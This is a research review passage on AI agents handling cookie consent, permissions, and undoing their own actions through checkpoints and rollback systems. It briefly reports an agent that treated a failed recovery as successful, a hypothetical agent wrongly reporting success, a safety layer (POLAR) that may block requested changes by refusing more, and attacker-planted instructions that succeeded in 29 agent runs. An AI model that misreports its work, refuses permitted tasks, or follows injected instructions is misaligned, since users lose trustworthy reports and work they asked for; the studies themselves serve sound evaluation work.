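On the social network, all three new designs made participants feel more in control without making their choices more accurate. An activity log with undo buttons could reassure an agent's user in the same way, so a survey asking whether she felt in control would not show whether she could actually withdraw a consent.

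### Approving what an agent asks for

An agent could avoid making choices the user never sees by asking each time. The old objection, which the Raskins made about confirmation boxes, is that people stop reading them. Kormylo and Adjerid cite a brain-scan study by Anderson and colleagues (2015), which found that people habituate less to computer warnings whose appearance changes. Their review also covers research on "privacy fatigue", in which people worn down by complicated controls disclose more over time.

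Their own experiment partly fits this. When the page said nothing about reversibility, log-ins rose from 92.3% in the first study to 95.8% in the third under the permissive default, and fell from about 58% to 55% under the protective one. People drifted towards whatever the page had selected, so the protective default made them more cautious with practice. When the page included either statement about reversibility, the effect of the defaults did not grow.

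Farronato and colleagues found that people closed banners more often as the week went on. But participants who could see a banner as often as every ten minutes answered much like those who saw one at most every hour. Asking people less often may not restore their attention after they have seen banners for years.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. In each scenario, the assistant wanted to pass personal data to a tool, such as a travel booking service. Participants could allow or refuse this, either just once or always. In a quarter of the questions, the request included data the tool didn't need.

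For the travel booking tool, participants chose "always" for 32.6% of the data and "this once" for another 45.4%. Across all tools, they were most willing to allow permanent sharing for entertainment and least willing for finance. They also withheld some data that the task required. For example, they refused 54% of requests for passport information, so an agent that needs a passport number to complete a booking will often have to stop.

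The more common error was sharing too much. When participants wrongly thought the agent needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Even when they correctly judged the data unnecessary, they agreed 38% of the time.

The scenarios were imagined and no real data was at stake, which may have made participants more willing to grant permissions. But Wu and colleagues also encouraged caution by asking about privacy concerns at the start and warning participants on every permission question that the agent might request too much. Someone waiting for a hotel booking gets no such reminder and may approve more.

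"Always share" also creates a lasting permission. The user sees the request once and isn't asked again before later disclosures under it. At least 82.8% of participants gave such a permission at least once. The study took about 18 minutes, too short to show whether people remember or ever revoke these permissions.

### Choices the user never saw

The smartphone trial in *Active Online Choices* included a design close to delegation. Participants could let a technology company, a mental health charity or a consumer organisation choose their settings. Many picked the technology company, whose settings suited the relaxed version of Alex. Participants acting for the very concerned Alex therefore made more mistakes than those who used the ordinary settings page. The Behavioural Insights Team attributes the preference to familiarity. Someone who picks a browser agent because she knows the brand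 may likewise get privacy choices she would not have made.

How much a user loses depends on what she wanted. Farronato and colleagues' model sorts people into three groups and estimates the weekly value to each group of accepting cookies everywhere or rejecting them everywhere. Both policies save the same amount of time, so their values differ only because of how well they match people's preferences. An agent that accepts nearly every banner comes close to the policy of accepting everywhere.

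| Group | Share of users | Better policy for them | Advantage over the other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptors | 45% | Accept everywhere | $2.18 a week |
| Discerners, who vary their choices most | 37% | Accept everywhere | $1.77 a week |
| Rejectors | 18% | Reject everywhere | $4.66 a week |

On these estimates, accepting everything is the better of the two policies for most users, but a minority lose more than twice as much as anyone else gains. The dollar values depend on the model's assumption that people understand what they are sharing, and all the participants were American. Lin reports that a later survey found similar privacy attitudes in a European sample, which makes the pattern somewhat more likely to hold in Berlin. Even if it does, an agent can't use the pattern to work out which group its user belongs to.

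Wu and colleagues propose a permission assistant that predicts how a user would answer permission requests, based on the user's earlier decisions and those of similar people. Its predictions matched participants' choices 66.9% of the time without any history and 85.1% overall, so about one in seven was still wrong overall. The assistant also learns from what people approved, including data they shared unnecessarily. Because it needs a record of the user's own choices, any banners an agent answered for the user would have to be left out. Otherwise, the assistant would learn the agent's habits as if they were the user's wishes.

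## Measurements of how hard websites make withdrawal

One extra click on a banner deters most people from an option they would otherwise pick, so the number of clicks it takes to reach the setting for withdrawing consent matters, as does what happens once the user gets there. Kancherla and colleagues measured both on real websites. They collected their data in the EU from March to June 2024, so their results are a baseline for reading later studies.

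### Finding the control

Kancherla and colleagues started with the 200 most popular domains on Tranco, a ranking that researchers use. Only 158 displayed a page. On each one, they opened a clean browser, accepted all cookies if the site let them, and then looked for a way to withdraw that acceptance. They looked first for an icon on the page, then for a link in the footer or elsewhere on the main page, and finally searched other pages they could reach from there. For comparison, they then cleared the browser and refused cookies from the start.

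Software recorded the cookies and network traffic, but a researcher had to search for the withdrawal control by hand. Sites put it in too many places, under too many names, for an ordinary program to find it reliably.

The researchers counted the steps needed to reach the control. They counted an icon that stays on the page as zero steps, like the original banner, and a footer link as one. They did not count the clicks needed to change the choice and save it.

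| Where the visitor could withdraw | All 158 sites | The 105 sites whose banner had an accept option |
|---|---|---|
| Icon on the page (no steps) | 8 | 8 |
| Link in the footer (one step) | 68 | 61 |
| Banner or icon on the privacy policy page (one step) | 6 | 4 |
| Settings inside a privacy or cookie policy (two or more steps) | 35 | 23 |
| Browser settings or opt-out links | 28 | 8 |
| After logging in | 1 | 1 |
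| By email or contact form | 3 | 0 |
| Nowhere | 9 | 0 |

According to the paper's summary, 33 of the 158 sites needed two or more steps to withdraw, and none needed that many to accept. The detailed table lists 35 such sites instead of 33. The abstract gives 20.5%, which is 33 of 161, because some of the paper's counts add up to 161 sites. These differences barely affect the result.

The mix of sites affects the result more. Twelve of the 35 sites in the detailed table had no accept option, so withdrawing on them can't be compared with accepting. The same is true of 23 of the 32 sites that sent visitors to their browser settings, a login page or an email address. An agent can accept only where a site offers the option. Of the 105 sites that did, 73 (70%) had the control at most one step away.

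A control one step away can still be hard to recognise. Footer links had names such as "Cookie Settings", "Privacy Settings" and "EU Privacy", and many didn't mention withdrawal. In privacy policies, the heading for withdrawal might be "Managing our analytics cookies". An earlier user study that Kancherla and colleagues cite found that people recognise a permanent icon more easily than a footer link, but only eight sites had one.

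The researchers also examined 225 less popular sites that used common consent software. Of these, 166 had an icon or a footer link. The rest included 11 sites with a paywall and three that mentioned a way to withdraw that didn't work.

### What changes in the browser

Kancherla and colleagues withdrew consent and then checked for advertising and analytics cookies, which generally require it. They found these cookies on 69 of the 120 sites that, by their count, let users withdraw consent through the same interface they used to accept. On most sites, the number of these cookies was no lower than after acceptance, and higher than after an initial refusal.

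A leftover cookie doesn't prove that a company still uses it, and the software that sorted the cookies by purpose makes some mistakes. The total of 120 sites used to calculate the 57.5% share is also uncertain. The researchers say they left out sites without a banner, but their detailed table has only 96 sites with both an accept option and a control in the same interface. The finding that many sites leave tracking cookies in place is therefore better supported than the exact share.

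Part of the explanation may be technical. Consent software runs on the page of the site that installed it, but some advertising cookies belong to the advertisers' own domains. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026), a study of opt-outs in California, reports that the software can restrict or delete almost none of these. The site can still be held responsible for them. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* reports that Spain's data protection authority fined the carmaker SEAT partly because it kept placing such cookies after visitors had withdrawn consent.

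Withdrawing consent usually changed the consent record as it should. But on 22 of 136 sites that followed IAB Europe's framework and allowed withdrawal, at least one copy of the record still permitted tracking. The same happened on 22 of 152 sites using OneTrust, the most common consent platform. On cisco.com, webex.com and opendns.com, withdrawing consent added a purpose to the record. On sourceforge.com, the record showed tracking as refused at first, and as permitted after the researchers withdrew consent.

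Refusing at the start was much more reliable than withdrawing later. Three of 150 sites under the framework (2%) still had a record permitting tracking after a refusal, compared with 16% after a withdrawal. Asking an agent to refuse from the beginning therefore makes it less likely that such a record remains, and it saves the user the trouble of finding the control later.

### Who learns of the withdrawal

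Kancherla and colleagues then looked for third parties that had received the acceptance but not the withdrawal. On 101 of the 136 sites under the framework, at least one third party received the consent record in a web request after the acceptance but received no updated record after the withdrawal. On 45 of those sites, no third party that had received the acceptance received the update. The advertising domains most often affected included criteo.com and Google's doubleclick.net.

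The count may include some sites where tracking stopped. If a site no longer contacts an advertiser after the withdrawal, the advertiser gets no new record, but the user may be content with that. On 68 of the 101 sites, however, third parties that hadn't received the update kept setting cookies, so they were clearly still in contact with the browser. A site could also inform a company directly from its own server, which the researchers couldn't observe.

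Third parties can instead ask the consent software for the current record, and the problem seemed smaller there. On 23 of 238 sites, at least one third party fetched the record after acceptance but not after withdrawal. The researchers couldn't follow the event listeners that alert a company's script to a change, so this count may be too high.

A company that stops reading its cookies may keep using the data it has already collected. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes this problem in an early version of the framework. A company that does this complies with the rule about access to the user's device but breaks the rule about processing personal data. Browser measurements can detect the access but not the processing.

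An agent could therefore return to the booking site, open the right link, refuse everything and truthfully report that it had done so, while much of the tracking continued.

### Sites that complied

Kancherla and colleagues found no violation in the interface or the cookies on 36 of the 158 popular sites. If all 36 are among the 82 sites where the control was at most one step away, then more than half of those 82 sites had cookie violations. Moving every control to the footer would help users find it but would not fix the cookie violations.

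In the larger sample of sites with recognised consent software, 251 of 281 offered withdrawal. Just over half of those 251 had no detected fault in either the consent record or its communication to third parties. Among the popular sites, those with such software were much more likely to have a withdrawal control that was easy to reach. The comparison is uneven, though, because many of the other sites showed no banner.

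### Banners and forms since 2024

*When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026), a study of dark patterns in consent banners, found a way to withdraw on 58% of EU domains, 46% of US domains and 60% of domains from a global list. It also found that 57% of EU domains have a mechanism that is hard to use. That leaves almost no EU domains with an easy mechanism if the 57% is a share of all EU domains, or about a quarter if it is a share of only those with a mechanism. Both figures are lower than the 82 of 158 sites in the 2024 baseline, but the studies chose and judged sites differently, so they don't establish a decline.

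*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) found that sites had set an average of 12.7 cookies before the visitor made any choice, 50.6 after an acceptance and 12.8 after a refusal. Marketing cookies made up 17% of the total before a choice, 34% after an acceptance and 13% after a refusal, which works out to roughly 2, 17 and 2 marketing cookies per site. The averages come from different numbers of sites, and the study measured the effect of refusing at the start, not of withdrawing an earlier acceptance.

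The extra cookies can also affect visits to other sites. For *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, researchers accepted banners on about 3,000 sites and then used the same browser to visit other sites. On about half of these, the browser sent trackers at least one cookie from the earlier acceptances before the visitor had made any choice there. Rejecting the new site's banner had no immediate effect, but after a reload the browser stopped sending a quarter of these cookies on average. An agent that accepts only a few banners would probably have a much smaller effect. But about 90% of the cookies came from at most 1% of the sites where banners were accepted, so accepting a banner on even one of those sites could still matter.

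The newsletter in the hotel task involves a different kind of consent, given through a web form. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used software to check 3,599 such forms for GDPR compliance. The software flagged 3,223 (89.6%) for not telling people how to withdraw consent. When the researchers checked a random sample of 150 forms by hand, however, they found that 99 (66%) lacked this information. The sample had one form per website, which may explain some of the gap, but the higher figure should be treated with caution. Neither figure shows whether unsubscribing works, because the study examined only what the forms displayed.

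### Signals from the browser

A browser signal could save the user from searching for a control on every site. Many businesses in California must obey one such signal, Global Privacy Control. It is the closest equivalent to withdrawal there, because visitors start out opted in. Many sites also have no banner to reopen. *PrivAudit* (2026), an audit under California's privacy law, found banners on only 27% of websites.

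Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites from Californian internet addresses between August and November 2025. They visited once without opting out, then tried to opt out in three ways: with the browser signal, with the sites' own consent software, and with consent records they inserted themselves.

With the signal on, about 47% of sites marked the visitor as having opted out, both among those that used an older type of consent record (610 of 1,310) and among those that used the newer type (515 of 1,092). An earlier study found only 15% for the newer type in April 2024, so compliance may have improved, although the samples differ.

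Even correct consent records often did not reach advertisers. In the visits without an opt-out, 82.7% of advertisers never received a consent record from any site. This figure measures missing connections between companies, not how often advertisers ignored refusals they had received. Opting out through a site's consent software passed the choice to more advertisers than the browser signal did.

Depending on the method, 54% to 60% of sites loaded fewer advertising resources after the opt-out, but almost none stopped loading them completely. Only 5% to 7% of sites dropped every tracking pixel, an invisible image that reports a visit, while 29% to 38% loaded as many as before or more. Some of the decrease may be chance, because advertising varies from one visit to the next and Aziz and Wilson didn't repeat the visits without an opt-out to measure how much. Not every remaining request is illegal,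 because California lets companies keep receiving data if they act only as a site's service providers, under contracts that outsiders can't see.

In the EU, the same signal can express a withdrawal of consent, according to *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025), but without a binding rule, sites may keep showing banners. If the user in Berlin turns the signal on and her agent then accepts a banner, the site receives two contradictory choices and may follow the one that permits tracking.

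### AI features and subscriptions

Companies also switch on options that nobody has accepted. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, collected 90 screenshots of AI features added to 53 existing products, among them WhatsApp, Notion and Adobe Acrobat. On the social network X, users needed five steps to stop the company from training AI on their personal data. On Snapchat, the AI assistant stayed at the top of the list of conversations and users couldn't remove it.

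These examples come from products that the researchers, their acquaintances and their social media followers happened to use. The researchers began collecting them in 2024, and companies may have changed the menus since. The examples show that such designs exist, but Beignon and colleagues deliberately give no figures for how common they are. The settings also differ in what they could undo. Removing an assistant from a screen would restore the earlier layout, but turning off training doesn't in itself remove what a model has already learned from a user's posts.

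There is less evidence on subscriptions. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) lists cancellation among the choices that dark patterns obstruct, but does not measure how many clicks or minutes it takes. It cites a study by Tran and colleagues, who followed privacy opt-out requests from submission to outcome. A substantial share of the requests failed, had an unclear result or required excessive extra steps.

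Cancelling a subscription can probably fail at more points than changing a cookie setting. The user may have to log in, decline offers to stay and wait for a confirmation, and she learns whether the cancellation worked only when the next payment is due. It would be useful to measure how long joining and leaving take and how many screens each requires, and then to check the next bill. The number of steps to a cookie control is not a substitute for these measurements.

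### Whether an agent could do it

No published study seems to have asked an agent to accept a website's tracking and later find and use the control for withdrawing consent. Results from audit software that Li and colleagues built weakly suggest that agents could find such a control. The software used an agent to search websites for forms with a stated purpose, such as subscribing to a newsletter. In a check of 48 English-language sites, the agent reached the form on about 94%. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, stopped it on one site, and it didn't find the form on two others.

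Withdrawal controls are likely to be harder to find than newsletter forms, because a company wants people to find its newsletter form but has little reason to draw attention to a setting that reduces its advertising income. The agent also had up to 30 steps per search, and collecting the forms took an average of 17.9 minutes per website. A user might accept that for one booking site, but probably not for every site her agent had visited.

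A proper test would have to separate the agent's failures from the websites'. Researchers could first withdraw consent by hand on each site and record the best result the site allows. They would then compare visits in which the agent accepts tracking and never changes the choice, accepts and later withdraws, or refuses from the start. Repeating each kind of visit several times would show how much the tracking varies by chance.

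The instruction should also vary between runs. "Withdraw consent on this booking site" names the task, while "undo the tracking you accepted" also requires the agent to remember where it clicked. Some runs should start in a new session without the agent's log, since a user may change her mind days later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing consent by hand stops the tracking on 40 of 100 sites, while the agent finds the control on 85 and stops the tracking on 34. A better agent could stop the tracking on at most six more sites, and stopping it on the other 60 would require changes by the websites or their advertisers. If the agent reported success on all 85, it would be wrong about the tracking on 51 of them.

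The researchers would need to wait briefly before checking the consent record, the cookies and the outgoing requests, because Kancherla and colleagues found that some sites take a few seconds to register a withdrawal. They should check again after reloading the page and on a visit the next day. To find out whether vendors had deleted the data they already held, the researchers would also have to request copies of it before deleting any cookies.

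## Experiments on restoring what an agent changed

After a user withdraws consent, she can't check from her own computer whether every vendor has stopped using her data. Files, code and databases are easier to study because researchers can copy them before an agent acts, let the agent make a mistake, undo it, and compare the result with the copy.

### Five classes for an agent's tools

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi published Reversibility Classes, a scheme that sorts an agent's actions by what the responsible party could restore afterwards. An action belongs to the class of its least reversible effect. The last column of the table applies the scheme to the hotel task.

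| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act alone | Reading the calendar |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state | Act, then tell the user | Adding a private calendar entry |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Booking a room with free cancellation |
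| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Booking a room that only the hotel's staff can cancel |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone | Sending travel dates to vendors |

R1 requires three conditions for exact restoration: a saved record, the power to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A log that lists every change may meet only the first.

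Unlike *Revisable by Design*, the scheme has a rule for disclosure. Content deliberately sent to outsiders belongs in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. A change that triggers a notification only as a by-product keeps the class it would have without the notification. A consent click is hard to classify because it could be R1 if treated as a browser setting, but is R4 if treated as the act that sends data to vendors.

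Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which programs offer tools to AI agents. They labelled 333 tools R0. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 R4 and only 31 R1.

The protocol already lets a tool's maker attach hints, for example that the tool only reads data or that it can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of them, higher for 85 and lower for 33. No hint can mark an action as compensable, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison differed.

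These differences would change when an agent asks for approval. If it had to ask before every action in R2 or above, an agent following the hints would ask about 41 tools that it could use freely under the registry. It could also use 20 tools without asking, although the registry requires approval for them. The hints mark ten of these 20 as read-only, while the registry marks them as irreversible.

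The comparison can't show which labels are right, because the registry's labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. He rated 148, and his ratings matched the registry's on 75. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1. He kept one in that class and moved the other 30 higher. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change. No independent reviewer has rated the tools.

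Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often such a policy would interrupt people by applying it to recordings of an agent working in simulated services. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one.

Under the policy, once the agent had read data, any tool that could send information out, including one that fetches a web page, counted as R4 unless the destination was on an approved list. In 29 of the recorded runs, an attacker's planted instructions succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The policy would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that required approval only before changes would have covered 18. The policy covered the other 11 because it treated fetching a web page as a way to send data out.

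### Restoring a file and losing a colleague's work

The third condition matters whenever other people use the same file. Suppose the user and a colleague share a travel plan. One paragraph says that the hotel is still open, and another says that dinner is on Friday. The agent enters the wrong hotel, the colleague moves dinner to Saturday, and the user then asks for the agent's change to be undone. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of doing this on small text files:

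- **Restore the saved copy.** The wrong hotel disappears, but dinner is on Friday again.
- **Restore only if nobody has edited the file since.** The software sees the colleague's edit and refuses, so the wrong hotel stays until somebody removes it by hand.
- **Merge three versions.** The software compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removes the hotel and leaves dinner on Saturday.

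Restoring the copy erased the later work in all eight tests that included a later edit. Merging kept that work in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merging software left the file unchanged because it couldn't determine which words to keep. The files were made up for the tests, so the results can't show how often such conflicts occur.

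The first method would get a perfect score on a test that only compares the file with the saved copy. A database test had the same problem. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed that row.

In Git, a program that records versions of code, the agent saved a version and then a colleague saved another. The documented undo command goes back one version, so it took the colleague's version off the current line of work and left the agent's in place. In 1992, Abowd and Dix described this problem of linear undo in a shared history. A check that refused the undo unless the agent's version was still the latest prevented the mistake.

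In another database test, the tool committed the agent's change before returning its result, so the database's rollback command could no longer undo it. The software could still restore the row from saved old values, as long as it first checked that nobody had changed the row again.

The same action can also be reversible on one computer but not on another. When software closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text typed in an editor with formatting. The setups differed in more than the browser, so the browser may not explain the difference. Either way, a designer can't tell from the name "close tab" alone whether the action can be undone.

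### Whether agents repair their own mistakes

In these tests the researchers' software did the restoring. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied whether an agent can find its own way back with a mouse and keyboard. They used two collections of desktop tasks, OSWorld for Linux and WindowsAgentArena for Windows, and built each test in four steps:

1. An agent completes a task. The researchers repeat its exact actions three times and keep the recording only if the task succeeds each time.
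2. They return to a point in the middle of the recording, and the same model deliberately goes wrong. In the short version it usually takes one wrong action, and in the long version up to five.
3. The agent gets a limited number of steps from there.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts only if the task then succeeds and the screen after the recovery almost exactly matched the earlier one.

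The last step detects changes that don't show on the screen, such as a different value in a hidden configuration file.

In one condition, the agent received only the original task, with no instruction to return to the earlier state. The table shows how often it did so on OSWorld.

| Model | At most 2 steps | At most 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
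| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Three of the rates fall when the agent has more steps, perhaps partly because of how the test counts successes. An agent that corrects the mistake and then continues the task fails the test because it does not end in the target state. The table therefore measures backward recovery but not forward recovery.

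In the other condition, the researchers told the agent to go back and showed it a picture of the target screen. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.86% (apparently percentage points), though no model recovered every time. General-purpose models gained the most, and UI-TARS and EvoCUA, which have extra training in operating computers, gained much less. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on recordings that only move forward has weakened the ability of UI-TARS and EvoCUA to go back, though these models also differ from the general-purpose ones in other ways.

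A further experiment set a harder test, whether recovery helped agents complete more tasks. A detector monitored the agent for errors and started a recovery when it found one. The success rate on OSWorld rose from 70.3% to 71.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% with Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 17.3% to 15.7% with UI-TARS and from 54.9% to 51.6% with EvoCUA. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

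A failed recovery can do harm because the agent may treat it as successful. In one case, the agent had to return to a screen with an open font menu. Instead, a terminal window ended up covering the document, and the agent continued as if the menu were open.

The scoring method is also imperfect. When its result differed from GPT-5.4's own judgement of whether a recovery had worked, human reviewers agreed with the scoring method in only 54% of cases. Because 87% of the OSWorld tasks take place outside the web, the study provides more evidence about repairing documents and settings than about taking back a choice on a website.

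### Going back to a checkpoint

Agents do better when software returns them to the right earlier point in a task. For 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed, Bang and colleagues reconstructed earlier points in each run by replaying the saved actions. Continuing from one of those points succeeded more often than starting over with the same number of attempts, although the advantage shrank as the number of attempts increased.

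Replaying actions is slow and can go wrong, so other systems save checkpoints as the agent works. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe one for engineering tasks:

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the software saves the agent's context (its instructions, earlier output and tool results) together with any changes to the files in its workspace.
2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it gets a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. It chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong.
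3. The software reverses later edits to the files, brings back deleted files and removes new ones. It also removes everything after the checkpoint from the agent's context.
4. The software adds the note to the context, and the agent continues from there.

Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with between 5 and 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it hadn't met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it carried on after a rejection and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The researchers also continued each of 50 failed runs in both ways from the same point. Carrying on rescued 8% of them, and AgentRewind rescued 30%.

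In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its data files, including six that were broken on purpose for testing. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. An agent that continued without undoing this made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its repairs each time, and it failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

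The gain probably depends on how often tasks involve operations that the usual tools can't reverse, such as deleting a database column. Many tasks in the benchmark include such operations. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The benchmark also gave the agent regular feedback that something was wrong. The agent in the hotel task doesn't get this feedback, because the booking site accepts a consent click even if the user would have objected to it.

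One variant of AgentRewind restored the agent's context but left the files as they were. It completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for an agent that never restored an earlier state. The agent had lost the record of its own actions while their effects remained. The same thing would happen to a browser agent if software restored its context but couldn't undo its changes to the websites it had used.

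### Deciding when to go back and what to remember

AgentRewind mainly relies on the agent to notice that it is stuck. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer that uses the same language model as the agent. The reviewer checks the run whenever the agent asks to go back, and otherwise every four to eight steps by default, or sooner if the run looks doubtful. If it decides on a rollback, the model traces the obstacle to a stretch of the run, then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch where the obstacle is absent, to keep as much finished work as possible.

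Before the rollback, the software also records what the agent has learned, separating lasting facts from claims about the current state. If the agent took a key from a drawer, the software can record that the drawer held a key but not that the agent has it, because the rollback will return the key to the drawer.

Yu and colleagues tested this method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, on household tasks in a text-based world, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. With three models, its average success rate was 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. It came first in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the ninth, a method that keeps written lessons and restores nothing did slightly better.

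Tests on the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3 compared the parts of the method:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 67.9% |
| Written lessons only | 70.5% |
| Rollback only | 69.4% |
| Rollback with written lessons | 76.8% |

Rollback can also make an agent perform worse. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, completed only 53.5% of the same tasks. It rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the new method.

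The written lessons might not help a user who wants to undo a consent click. "Clicking 'accept all' opens the search form" is a correct and lasting fact about the booking site. If the agent keeps this lesson after the rollback, it has a good reason to click the button again, unless the lesson also records that the user objected. All three benchmarks would count the repeated click as progress, since they reward finishing the task.

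A system can also undo changes by reversing its recorded actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called STRATUS that makes repairs in limited transactions and keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out. A severity score determines whether the changes stay, and if they don't, a separate undo agent reverses them. In the hotel task, reversing the latest actions first would cancel the room before reaching the consent click, as the Revision Absorber would.

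### How a restored agent can pay twice

Zhuang and colleagues say that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It avoids repeating those made before the chosen checkpoint by copying their results from its log, but it doesn't do this for those made after the checkpoint.

Suppose the agent pays €260 for the room at step 30, gets stuck on the calendar at step 35, and goes back to step 25. Its context now ends before the payment, while the booking site still has the reservation and the money. The agent sees an unfinished task, chooses a room and pays again, so the user has two reservations and has paid €520. The agent's note about the failed attempt mentions the first payment only if the agent chose to record it.

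As Waghmare and Sufi describe it, ACRFence records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent may retry after returning to a checkpoint. In the example, the software would keep the payment in a separate record that the restoration doesn't change. If the agent tried to pay again, the software could block the second payment or give the agent the existing confirmation.

Software can easily recognise a repeated request if it is identical to the first. But a language model may not behave the same way twice, and after being restored to an earlier state it might choose another room at €255. The software would then have to work out whether the agent has lost its record of the first booking or the user wants two rooms, and asking her would be safer than guessing.

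### Looking for a way back before acting

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, checks whether it can find a way back before it lets an agent change anything. A person first writes a catalogue of the tools in a particular field, with the action that would reverse or compensate for each one. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches the catalogue for a sequence of actions that would undo it and gives each action a score. For an action that compensates with some loss, the score is:

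confidence in the catalogue entry × (1 − loss)

An exact reversal has no loss, and an action that cannot be undone scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80.

In an invented example, the catalogue gives "cancel the booking" a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 when cancellation is free. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the agent may book. If a large cancellation fee raises the loss to 0.30, the score falls to 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, and POLAR doesn't allow the booking. The result depends on the confidence and loss values, which a person chose. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that finding a sequence doesn't prove that it would work.

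The experiments tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark gives each run a reward for completing the task correctly. In the airline tasks, the average reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models and fell for the two that had done best without POLAR. Across all three fields, it rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. In the shop tasks, the reward of one of the larger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

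POLAR would cause such a drop if it blocked changes that the customer asked for. The gains are also hard to interpret, because the reward doesn't measure harm prevented and the experiment can't separate the benefit of searching for a way to restore the earlier state from that of refusing more often. POLAR can also ask for confirmation where it would otherwise refuse, but Kang and colleagues give no comparable results for that version. A user booking a cheap, non-refundable room may accept the risk, so a question would suit her better than a refusal.

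### Showing what a rollback leaves behind

A user can deal with what a rollback has missed only if she knows about it. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a screen for supervising an agent that works in several applications. For each item in a task, it shows what the user wants, what must stay the same and what the application currently displays. For the hotel task, what the user wants could be a room in Lisbon, and she could mark all her existing appointments as things that must stay the same.

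TaskVM labels each of the agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM shows a dialog that lists the steps it would replay or restore and flags the effects it can't compensate for automatically. A separate verifier then checks new screenshots, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's report.

In Yang and colleagues' main user study of TaskVM, 37 people followed recorded runs in both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface, so the agent did equally well in both. Participants reported more control over recovery and more trust with TaskVM. Fourteen of them returned to try it with a live model on their own tasks, where they used the recovery functions and asked for more of them.

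Most of these findings are about how people felt. Because the runs were recorded, the main study couldn't show whether TaskVM helps people recover better. People can feel more in control without making better choices, as in the Behavioural Insights Team's social network trial. A useful next test would be to ask people after a rollback which effects remained.

The verifier is also limited in checking consent because it relies on what the screen shows. It can detect that a calendar entry is gone or that a protected appointment is unchanged. But after the agent closes a consent banner, the page usually no longer shows the agent's choice, so the verifier would have nothing to check unless someone reopened the settings.

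### Recovery on other people's systems

Few researchers test recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. They found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling, recovering or giving it up, and they call rollback the rarest capability. They also argue that existing evaluations, which mostly score the quality of an agent's answers, can't measure how well it manages what it keeps. They propose scoring changes to stored information and duties to repair them, but so far this is only a pilot.

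The survey includes a partly completed purchase in what an agent must keep track of, even though the purchase is recorded elsewhere. The recovery experiments mostly leave such cases out. The experiments that achieved exact restoration used test files, local databases, virtual desktops and text-based worlds, where the researchers controlled everything that could change. POLAR was tested on refusing actions, and its bookings were simulated, so its results don't show whether a cancellation would have worked.

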